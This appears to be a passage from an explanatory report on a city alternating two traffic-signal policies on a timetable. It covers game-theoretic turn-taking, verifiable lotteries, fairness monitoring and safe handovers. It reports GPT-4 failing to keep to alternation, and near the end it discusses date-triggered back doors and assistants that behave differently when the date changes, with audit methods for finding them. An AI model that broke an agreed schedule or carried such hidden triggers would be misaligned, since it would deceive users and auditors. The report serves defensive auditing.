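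In *Using Turn Taking to Mitigate Conflict and Coordination Problems*, Lau and Mui (2005) studied a game of the first kind, in which two players earn something only if they coordinate, and each prefers a different way of doing so. A player who refuses a bad turn gets nothing that round and also ends the turn-taking, so accepting is better at any discount factor. Software makes it easy to set acceptance as the default, since the controller can hand over on the agreed date unless both groups tell it not to.

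In Lau and Mui's model, the players can't talk beforehand. They choose at random until they happen to coordinate, and alternate from then on. With payoffs of 3 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, each player expects 0.75 from a single game without turn-taking, 1.81 a round with one-round turns, and 1.69 a round with five-round turns. Longer turns make going first worth more, so the players hold out longer for it at the start.

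### Keeping the rest of the deal attractive

If a party can get something better than the old signals by refusing, the timetable has to remain worth continuing for that party at every date. Fudenberg and Maskin's exact procedure for a shared discount factor doesn't ensure this. With a weekly factor of 0.9, group 1 can expect only 5.26 a week once the first three weeks have passed. If it could get 5.5 by leaving, it would leave then.

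Their second lemma removes this weakness. For any margin, sufficiently patient parties can follow a fixed sequence that gives each of them exactly the agreed average and whose remaining value always stays within that margin of the average. The proof replaces single policies with short cycles that are each close to the target. The city could use two ten-week cycles, one with five weeks of A and one with seven, and use the exact procedure to choose which cycle comes next. At the start of any cycle, the worst group 1 could face is the five-week version repeated forever, worth about 5.5 a week. With hundred-week cycles containing 59 or 61 weeks of A, the worst case would be about 5.95. The parties would have to be much more patient, though, because a whole cycle now takes the place of a single turn.

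Fudenberg and Maskin needed this for their theory of how players enforce agreements. If a player breaks the sequence, the others spend a fixed number of periods holding that player to the lowest payoff they can impose. They then move to a new sequence that is worse for the offender and rewards the players who carried out the punishment. The threat works only if, at every date, continuing the original sequence is worth more than gaining for one period by breaking it and then facing the punishment and the new sequence.

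Short turns are preferable for the same reason. The table shows group 1's prospects at the worst handover in each timetable, excluding any loss from switching.

| Timetable | Weekly discount factor 0.99 | Weekly discount factor 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| ABABA | 5.98 | 5.79 |
| AAABB | 5.97 | 5.68 |
| A for 12 weeks, B for 8 | 5.88 | 4.76 |
| A for 60 weeks, B for 40 | 5.39 | 3.07 |
| A for 3 years, B for 2 years | 4.50 | 3.00 |

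If group 1 could force the city to adopt policy C, worth 5, by refusing to hand over, the timetable of 12 and 8 weeks would hold at a factor of 0.99 but not at 0.9. Carry-over and timed trips are both reasons for long turns, but the city should probably lengthen turns only as far as the groups' confidence in the deal allows.

The city also has to decide how to penalize a refused turn. Under the largest-shortfall rule, group 2 gets a lost week of B back as soon as the refusal ends. That restores group 2's share but doesn't discourage group 1 from refusing. With a weekly discount factor of 0.99, group 1 gains 5 points this week and loses 4.95 in present value next week. Requiring two weeks of B for every week refused would deter refusals.

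Parties should also have to accept or leave the arrangement as a whole. Jackson and Sonnenschein let parties quit their mechanism after seeing all the outcomes, and showed that they rarely want to when there are many decisions. If parties could opt out of single decisions, some could manipulate the mechanism by lying and then opting out selectively.

### Where a public lottery still helps

Fudenberg and Maskin's theorem concerns whether sufficiently patient parties can sustain an agreed set of payoffs without a lottery. Yamamoto (2010), in *The use of public randomization in discounted repeated games*, instead fixes the level of patience and asks which payoffs the parties can sustain. The paper gives an example in which the set of sustainable payoffs has gaps, however close the discount factor is to 1. The players can sustain two outcomes but not every mixture of them. A public lottery would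 remove the gaps, because the players could draw between the two outcomes at the start. In the example, more patience can even remove an outcome that less patient players could sustain without randomising.

Both results can be true because the patience needed may differ between mixtures, so some mixtures may still be unattainable at any given discount factor. The traffic bargain is probably safe, as it gives both groups 6 when they would get 0 without a deal. The risk is greater for a party that gets barely more than it could get alone, because a slight dip in its prospects is enough to make it leave.

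A fixed end date can also make a lottery necessary again. Olszewski (1998) found a class of two-player games with a known last round in which players who discount future payoffs can sustain the full range of outcomes only with a public lottery. A city can avoid a known last turn by renewing the agreement well before it expires.

### Governments that took turns

Colombia's Liberal and Conservative parties agreed to alternate the presidency every four years from 1958 to 1974, after a decade of violence between their supporters and a period of military rule. They also divided ministries and legislative seats equally and wrote the rotation into the constitution. All three handovers took place on time, but the deal shut out everybody else. In 1970 the former dictator Gustavo Rojas Pinilla narrowly lost to the official candidate. His supporters alleged fraud, and a guerrilla movement, M-19, named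 itself after the date of the election.

Israel has tried rotation with mixed results. After a near-tie in 1984, Shimon Peres of Labour served as prime minister for about two years and handed over to Yitzhak Shamir of Likud in October 1986, as agreed. In 2020 Benjamin Netanyahu and Benny Gantz also agreed to rotate, with Netanyahu serving the first 18 months, and parliament changed a Basic Law to protect the deal. The government then failed to pass a budget by the December deadline, which automatically triggered an election. Netanyahu stayed in office as caretaker, and Gantz never became prime minister.

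Three cases are too few to show what makes a rotation last, but the 2020 failure fits the argument about defaults. The law protected Gantz's turn against a direct refusal, but a missed budget deadline left the incumbent in place. A city agreement could fail the same way if, say, a delayed safety check on B left A running.

### Whether people take turns without being told to

In *Which Way to Cooperate* (2011), Kaplan and Ruffle tested when pairs of strangers who couldn't talk to each other settle on taking turns. In each of 80 rounds, both players privately drew a number from 1 to 5 and chose whether to enter or stay out. A player who entered alone earned the number they drew. If both entered, each earned a third of their own number.

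A pair can cooperate by alternating, which earns 3 points a round on average, or by each entering only on a 3, 4 or 5, which earns 2.88. Surprisingly few players alternated, and the most common choice was to enter on high numbers. When the researchers added 100 to every number, entering only on high numbers earned an average of about 75 a round, compared with 103 for alternating. At least 95% of the players who cooperated then took turns.

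People seem to alternate readily when every turn is worth about the same, but otherwise prefer to claim the turns that matter most to them. This suggests using a simple timetable for ordinary weeks, and something like a limited number of claims per person when some decisions matter much more than others.

Experience also helps people take turns. Cason, Lau and Mui (2013), in *Learning, teaching, and turn taking in the repeated assignment game*, gave participants a new partner for each repeated game. Those who had successfully taken turns before taught later partners to do the same, more often when the conflict between partners was mild. Hugh Sibly and John Tisdell found that half of the pairs took turns in a modified prisoner's dilemma with a fixed number of rounds.

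In an experiment by Simin He and Jiabin Wu, adding a compromise option to a game of this kind kept fixed pairs from learning to alternate, although alternating would have earned them more. Policy C could likewise keep the city's residents from learning to rotate if they haven't worked out that a rotation would give each group 6 instead of 5.

### Whether language models take turns

If residents let AI assistants negotiate and vote for them, it matters whether the assistants take turns as well. In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, first released in 2023, Elif Akata and colleagues tested this by having language models play ten-round games against each other and against simple scripted opponents. In a game where the players preferred different ways of coordinating, GPT-4 kept choosing its own favourite, even against an opponent that alternated. It recognised the pattern when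 asked to predict the opponent's moves, and it began to alternate once the researchers made it state a prediction before each choice.

GPT-4 is several generations old, so its failure is poor evidence about the assistants residents would use in 2026. Newer assistants are still worth testing for the gap between what GPT-4 predicted and how it played. A city that relied on assistants would need to watch them through several handovers, including some where their own side loses, because an assistant that describes the timetable correctly may not keep to it.

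## Checking a schedule before and during use

Whatever system carries out the timetable, the city has three claims to test:

- The controller ran the policies in the agreed order.
- Each policy and each group got the agreed share.
- The junctions were safe under every policy and at every change of policy.

The city could follow the order exactly but use a faulty version of B, or deliver the right shares but make a dangerous handover, so each claim needs its own evidence.

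### Reading a log and testing a lottery

Residents can check whether the city followed the five-week schedule ABABA by comparing it with the log. A single mismatched week proves a breach. The same check can't prove a breach of a weekly lottery, because a lottery can produce any sequence of weeks, even a whole year of B.

Suppose an official who favours group 2 secretly redraws about one in five of the draws that come up A. The probability of A then falls from 60% to 55%. If residents want an 80% chance of noticing and accept a 5% risk of a false alarm, the number of draws they need is

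n = (1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4) + 0.84 × √(0.55 × 0.45))² / 0.05²

or about 760, which takes more than 14 years of weekly draws. They also have to test only once, at the end, because anyone who repeats a 5% test every week will get a false alarm sooner or later. A dishonest timetable is much easier to catch. If the city spread a 55% share of A as evenly as possible, it would run ABABAB, and the sixth week would already be wrong.

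This assumes that the log is genuine. Kroll and colleagues point out in *Accountable Algorithms* (2017) that logs are ordinary files, which people can rewrite to show events that never happened. For this reason, operators often send sensitive logs to a separate system with restricted access. Both groups of residents could also keep their own copies.

A log entry for A also doesn't prove that the controller ran the version of A that engineers had verified. Kroll and colleagues recommend cryptographic commitments for this. The city computes a short code from the program and publishes it before the timetable starts. The code reveals nothing about the program, and nobody can later find a different program that matches it. The city can also use a zero-knowledge proof to show that the committed program produced a particular decision from particular data, while keeping the program and data private.

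### Draws that anyone can repeat

An operator who publishes a lottery's source code can still run the program thousands of times in a few minutes and announce the result they like best. Kroll and colleagues cite the American lottery for 50,000 immigrant visas a year. Its software appears to take random numbers from the computer's operating system, so nobody can repeat a draw to check it. Programming errors led the State Department to announce wrong results for the 2012 lottery, and some applicants suspect that the government picks the winners.

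The remedy is to compute every draw from a seed, a random number that the operator can't control. Educated Guesswork's *Verifiably selecting taxpayers for random audit* lists what the operator must publish before anyone knows the seed: the options in a fixed order, the program that turns a seed into a choice, and the method for producing the seed. An operator who could change any of these after learning the seed could steer the result.

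The two groups of residents could produce the seed themselves:

1. Each group picks a number from 0 to 4 and publishes a commitment to it.
2. Both groups reveal their numbers.
3. The city adds the numbers and divides by 5. A remainder of 0, 1 or 2 selects A, and a remainder of 3 or 4 selects B.

If either group picks at random, all five remainders are equally likely, whatever the other group does. The commitments prevent one group from waiting to see the other's number before choosing its own. Each group has to mix a long secret value into its commitment, because otherwise anyone could find its number by trying all five possibilities.

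A group that sees it will dislike the result can still refuse to reveal its number. The city could then give the week to the other group. *Verifiable Randomness for Blockchain-Based Lottery Systems* (2026), which proposes a public platform where every participant contributes part of the randomness, describes two other defences. Participants can put down a deposit that they lose if they withhold their numbers, or the system can run the numbers through a calculation so slow that nobody knows the result in time to decide whether to withhold.

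The city could instead use a beacon, a public service that publishes signed random numbers at fixed times. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology runs one. *Cryptocurrency Smart Contracts for Distributed Consensus of Public Randomness* (2019) warns that whoever controls a simple beacon can predict or influence its numbers. Kroll and colleagues suggest mixing several sources, so that the result stays random as long as at least one source is honest.

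With a public seed, residents can repeat each draw and compare the result with the log. They can then prove a single secret redraw as easily as a wrong week in a timetable, without needing 760 draws. But the city needs a new seed every week. With one seed for the whole year, anyone could compute all the draws in advance, and the lottery would become a timetable in random order. Honest draws can also miss the agreed shares by chance, so verifying them shows that the city followed the procedure, not that each policy got its share.

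### An alarm for missed shares

To check the shares, the city can keep a running total of A's shortfall, adding 0.6 every week and subtracting 1 if A ran that week. The alarm goes off when either policy falls further behind its share than it ever would under the timetable.

The largest deviation for ABABA is 0.4 turns, so the city can set the limit at 0.5. Any wrong week then sets off the alarm immediately, because at any point only one whole number of A weeks is within half a turn of the target.

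Longer blocks need a looser limit, which makes the alarm slower. Suppose the city runs 12 weeks of A and 8 of B, starting halfway through a block of A, with a limit of 2.4 turns. If A stays on for a week too long, the alarm goes off that week. But if B takes over after three weeks instead of six, the alarm doesn't go off until week 10. The city therefore needs to compare the log with the timetable as well as watch the shares.

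Software for this kind of monitoring exists, though researchers built it to detect discrimination. In *Stream-Based Monitoring of Algorithmic Fairness*, Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2025) use a language for writing conditions on incoming data. They turned to monitoring because proving fairness in advance is often infeasible for systems with learned components and many possible inputs. *FairMon* (2026) presents a tool that warns as soon as such a condition becomes true and charts violations. Its example condition compares error rates between groups for COMPAS, a program that predicts whether offenders will reoffend. A limit on the shortfall would be a much simpler condition.

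Sometimes the city can't directly observe which policy is running. If a company hosts an AI assistant, for example, users may have to infer the policy from the assistant's answers. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (2025) develops monitors for opaque systems, which estimate fairness from the current run, with statistical error bounds. Relying on such estimates brings back some of the uncertainty that makes lotteries hard to check.

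A timetable also doesn't make it any quicker for the city to check whether the groups got their 6 points a week, and not just their turns. If weekly payoffs vary around their expected values with a standard deviation of 1 point, detecting a loss of half a point takes about 32 weeks at the error rates used for the lottery.

### Checking quotas when opinions shift

Under a quota rule with two fixed groups, the city only has to count each group's wins. The check becomes much harder if people agree with different neighbours on different decisions. Any set of voters could then be a group that got less than its share, and thirty voters can form more than a billion sets.

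*Verifying Proportionality in Temporal Voting* (Elkind, Obraztsova and colleagues, 2025) proves that checking whether a schedule satisfies justified representation, or either of its stronger versions, PJR and EJR, is coNP-complete, even with only two options. No known method solves such problems quickly in every case, and most computer scientists expect that none exists.

One of their proofs, for a weaker condition and three options, takes the problem of finding out whether any ten people out of 100 all know one another and turns it into a vote. There are 100 rounds and 1,000 voters, of whom 900 always get their favourite option. The other 100 voters stand for the people in the problem, and a group of them shares an approved option in every round only if they all know one another. Ten voters are 1% of the electorate, so ten who all know one another would be due one of the 100 decisions, but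 they got none. To certify the result as proportional, a checker has to rule out every such group of ten.

Elkind and colleagues also found easier cases. The check is manageable if there are few voters, or if voters who approve an option never stop approving it. If there are two options and everyone approves at least one, checking the basic condition only requires counting the people whose sole approved option lost every time. The result passes if there are too few of them to be due a decision. PJR and EJR are probably still hard to check in this case, but this is a conjecture.

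The city still needs the check even if it uses a rule that guarantees proportional results. Outside events, such as an emergency, can override the rule in some rounds, and the guarantee then no longer covers the whole sequence.

The city can instead test the sequence against FJR+, the condition in *Full Justified Representation in Temporal Voting* that implies EJR. The test only counts approvals:

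1. Choose a level, such as two decisions, and collect all the voters who approved fewer decisions than that.
2. For each round, find the option that most of them approve and count its supporters.
3. Add up the counts. If the sum is larger than the level times the total number of voters, these voters got too little.
4. Repeat this for every level up to the number of rounds.

In one example, three drivers and two pedestrians disagree on six signal changes, and the pedestrians win only one. At a level of two, the pedestrians are the voters to check. Both support the same option in all six rounds, which gives a sum of 2 × 6 = 12. This is more than 2 × 5 = 10, so the result fails, and the test identifies the pedestrians as the group that lost out. If they had won two changes, the result would have passed at every level. An extra rule deals with exact ties.

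The method can ignore smaller groups because adding people to a group never lowers its counts. If any group of voters below a given level got too little, the set of all voters below that level also fails the test.

A sequence can fail this test and still satisfy EJR, because FJR+ is stricter. An honest controller can also fail, since no rule that decides round by round can always satisfy EJR. The city should therefore treat a failed test as a reason to investigate, not as proof of cheating.

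### What the safety proof has to include

The proofs that A and B are safe depend on a mathematical model of the junction, as guaranteed safe AI requires. Once the controller can switch policies, the model must also include whatever determines which policy the controller uses.

A small junction with up to nine cars waiting, up to nine pedestrians waiting and three settings of the lights has 10 × 10 × 3 = 300 states. If the city used a timetable, a population split and a quota rule together, the number would grow like this:

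| Part of the model | Possible values | States so far |
|---|---|---|
| Junction | 300 | 300 |
| Week of the cycle | 5 | 1,500 |
| District label, north or south | 2 | 3,000 |
| Quota counter | 5 | 15,000 |

If the quota counter stores the drivers' shortfall, it has only five values, from −0.4 to 0.4 in steps of 0.2. If it stored both sides' wins instead, it could take more than 500,000 values over the first 1,000 decisions.

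The clock can cause a similar explosion in the number of states. In a model that counts time in ten-second steps, a five-week cycle has 302,400 steps, and the junction and clock alone have about 91 million states. Engineers can avoid this by leaving out the clock and proving that a handover is safe whenever it happens. For a plain timetable, that leaves two policies and 300 junction states, or 600 combinations, to check. The proof also holds if the clock is wrong. But it has to cover handovers that the city never plans, such as one in the middle of the rush hour, and some of those may really be unsafe.

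### Handing over at a safe state

Alternating between two safe policies can be dangerous. Imagine a junction of a main road and a side road, each with room for 50 cars. In every period, policy A clears the main road and lets the side-road queue onto it, where the queue doubles as other cars join. Policy B clears the side road and sends the main-road queue there, where it also doubles. Under either policy alone, both roads are empty after two periods. Alternating every period has a very different result:

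| Period | Policy | Cars on main road | Cars on side road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 10 | 0 |
| 1 | B | 0 | 20 |
| 2 | A | 40 | 0 |
| 3 | B | 0 | 80 |

Policy A is safe if it starts with at most 50 cars on the main road and 25 on the side road, because the side-road queue doubles under A. For B, the limits are 25 on the main road and 50 on the side road. After period 2, the main road has 40 cars, which is within A's limit but above B's, so the handover to B leads to an overflow. Engineers therefore have to show that the state at every handover lies inside the next policy's proven safe region.

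Control engineers have long known that switching between stable systems can make the whole unstable. Shorten, Wirth and colleagues review the conditions under which this happens in *Stability Criteria for Switched and Hybrid Systems*. *Stability with respect to periodic switching laws does not imply global stability* (2025) describes systems that settle down under every constant setting and every constant blend of settings, but become unstable under some periodic switching. A timetable is periodic switching, so even years of testing A alone and B alone could miss the instability.

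A minimum running time for each policy is often enough to prevent instability. Shorten and colleagues explain that switching between individually stable systems keeps the whole stable if the switches are far enough apart. In the example, two periods are enough because the roads are empty by then and either policy can safely take over. This result is for linear systems, where a state twice as bad takes no longer to shrink by half. Some nonlinear systems settle so slowly from bad states that no fixed minimum works for every starting state.

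Jiang and Clark (2026), in *Verification Framework for the Union of Control Barrier Functions*, derive the minimum time from the safety proof itself. Each of their controllers has a score that is positive in its safe region, and may only take actions that keep the score from falling below zero. The system switches from one controller to another under three conditions:

- The current state is in both controllers' safe regions.
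- The current controller has little room left to choose safe actions.
- The next controller has plenty of room.

A controller thus starts with plenty of room and can hand over only when it has little left. The system has to move some distance first, which takes a minimum amount of time because its speed is limited.

Jiang and Clark's method switches policies when the remaining room shrinks, whereas a timetable switches on a set date. The city could combine the two by making a handover due on a set date and carrying it out at the next state that is safe for both policies. It would then also need proof that such a state will come, because otherwise A could keep the junction safe but never bring it into B's safe region, and group 2 would wait forever. *A Class of Control Certificates to Ensure Reach-While-Stay for Switched Systems* (2017) addresses this kind of requirement, in which the system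 must stay in a safe set until it reaches a goal set. For the handover from A to B, the goal set is B's safe region.

Real traffic signals also take time to switch plans. According to the US Federal Highway Administration, controllers that receive a new timing plan go through a transition that interrupts coordination across the network. During that time the city is running neither A nor B, so the transition needs its own proof.

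### Clocks, labels, updates and emergencies

**Clock errors.** If the clocks at two neighbouring junctions differ by ten minutes, one junction runs A while the other runs B for ten minutes at every handover. Proofs for a city that runs A everywhere or B everywhere don't cover this mixture. Engineers can extend the proofs to mixed neighbours, or start the handover with one central message and check what happens if some junctions miss it. The controller should also record the time it used for each decision because, as Kroll and colleagues note, nobody can reproduce a clock-reading program's behaviour without knowing what time it read.

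**Wrong group labels.** Suppose 60% of an assistant's users should have policy A and 40% policy B, but the system mislabels one user in twenty in each group. A's share drops only to 59%, because most of the errors cancel out. An alarm based on shares would barely register this, even though 5% of users have the wrong policy. The operator has to check the labels of a sample of users. If a policy is safe only for its own group, the model also needs both the recorded label and the true one.

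American election officials have sometimes used uncertified updates to voting software because they wanted new features or fixes quickly. The city could face the same pressure halfway through a cycle. It should verify every update before installing it, and wait until the end of the cycle to install it unless it fixes a safety problem. Even if only A changes, its safe region may change too, so engineers have to recheck the handovers in both directions. The update must also preserve the counters, or a policy that is behind will lose the turns it is due.

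**Emergency suspension.** An emergency policy must be able to take over from any state, not just the planned handover states, and A or B must then be able to take over from it safely. The log should record who suspended the timetable, why, and which policy ran in the meantime, because these details determine whether anyone is due compensation.

### Repaying missed turns

If the city goes back to the old fixed-time signals during an emergency, both groups lose out. It can pause the timetable and later resume where it left off, without making up time for either group. If it runs A or B instead, that policy gets more than its share of the time.

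Suppose that after 12 weeks of A and four of B, an emergency forces the city to run A for B's last four weeks. B is then four turns short. Because B is due 0.4 turns every week, each week of B reduces the shortfall by only 0.6 turns, so making it up takes 4/0.6, or about 6.7 weeks, rather than four. If the city ran another 12 weeks of A first, the make-up weeks would be worth 11% less to a group with a weekly discount factor of 0.99.

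During repayment, the shortfall is still above its normal limit, so the usual alarm would go off every week. The city needs a different rule for this period, requiring B to run and its shortfall to fall by 0.6 a week until it is back within the limit. The only exceptions should be delays that the safety rules require.

Making up missed turns all at once becomes harder to accept after a long suspension. A year of nothing but A leaves B 20.8 turns short, and making those up at once would take about 35 consecutive weeks of B. The city could alternate A and B weekly instead, but B's shortfall would then fall by only 0.1 turns a week and take four years to clear. The groups should agree in advance how quickly to make up missed turns, while neither knows which of them will be behind.

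### Testing every phase

An auditor who tests the controller during a week of A learns nothing about B, so auditing a timetable has to include tests of A, B, the change in each direction, and the move into and out of an emergency. The auditor should also test the end of the cycle because the counter resets there, even though ABABA has A on both sides of the reset.

Scheduled changes can also make hidden triggers harder for auditors to detect. Kroll and colleagues describe back doors, hidden modifications that make software misbehave when it receives a special input known only to an attacker. A date can serve as that input, so auditors treat unexplained date-dependent behaviour as a sign of a hidden trigger. But under a timetable, the controller's behaviour changes with the date by design. Someone could hide a malicious change among the planned ones, for example by making B fail only in its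 tenth turn.

The city can make such a trigger easier to find by withholding the date from the policies. A small, separate scheduler reads the clock and sends the controller only the name of the policy to run, A or B. Auditors can inspect the scheduler line by line, then run A on the same traffic with the system clock set to many different dates. Any difference in A's decisions is a fault.

This separation is harder to achieve for an AI assistant if one neural network carries out both policies. Users' messages may reveal the date to the network, for example by mentioning the news, even if the scheduler withholds it. Auditors could give the assistant the same requests in several turns of A, with and without clues to the date, and investigate any differences in its responses that are larger than its normal variation.
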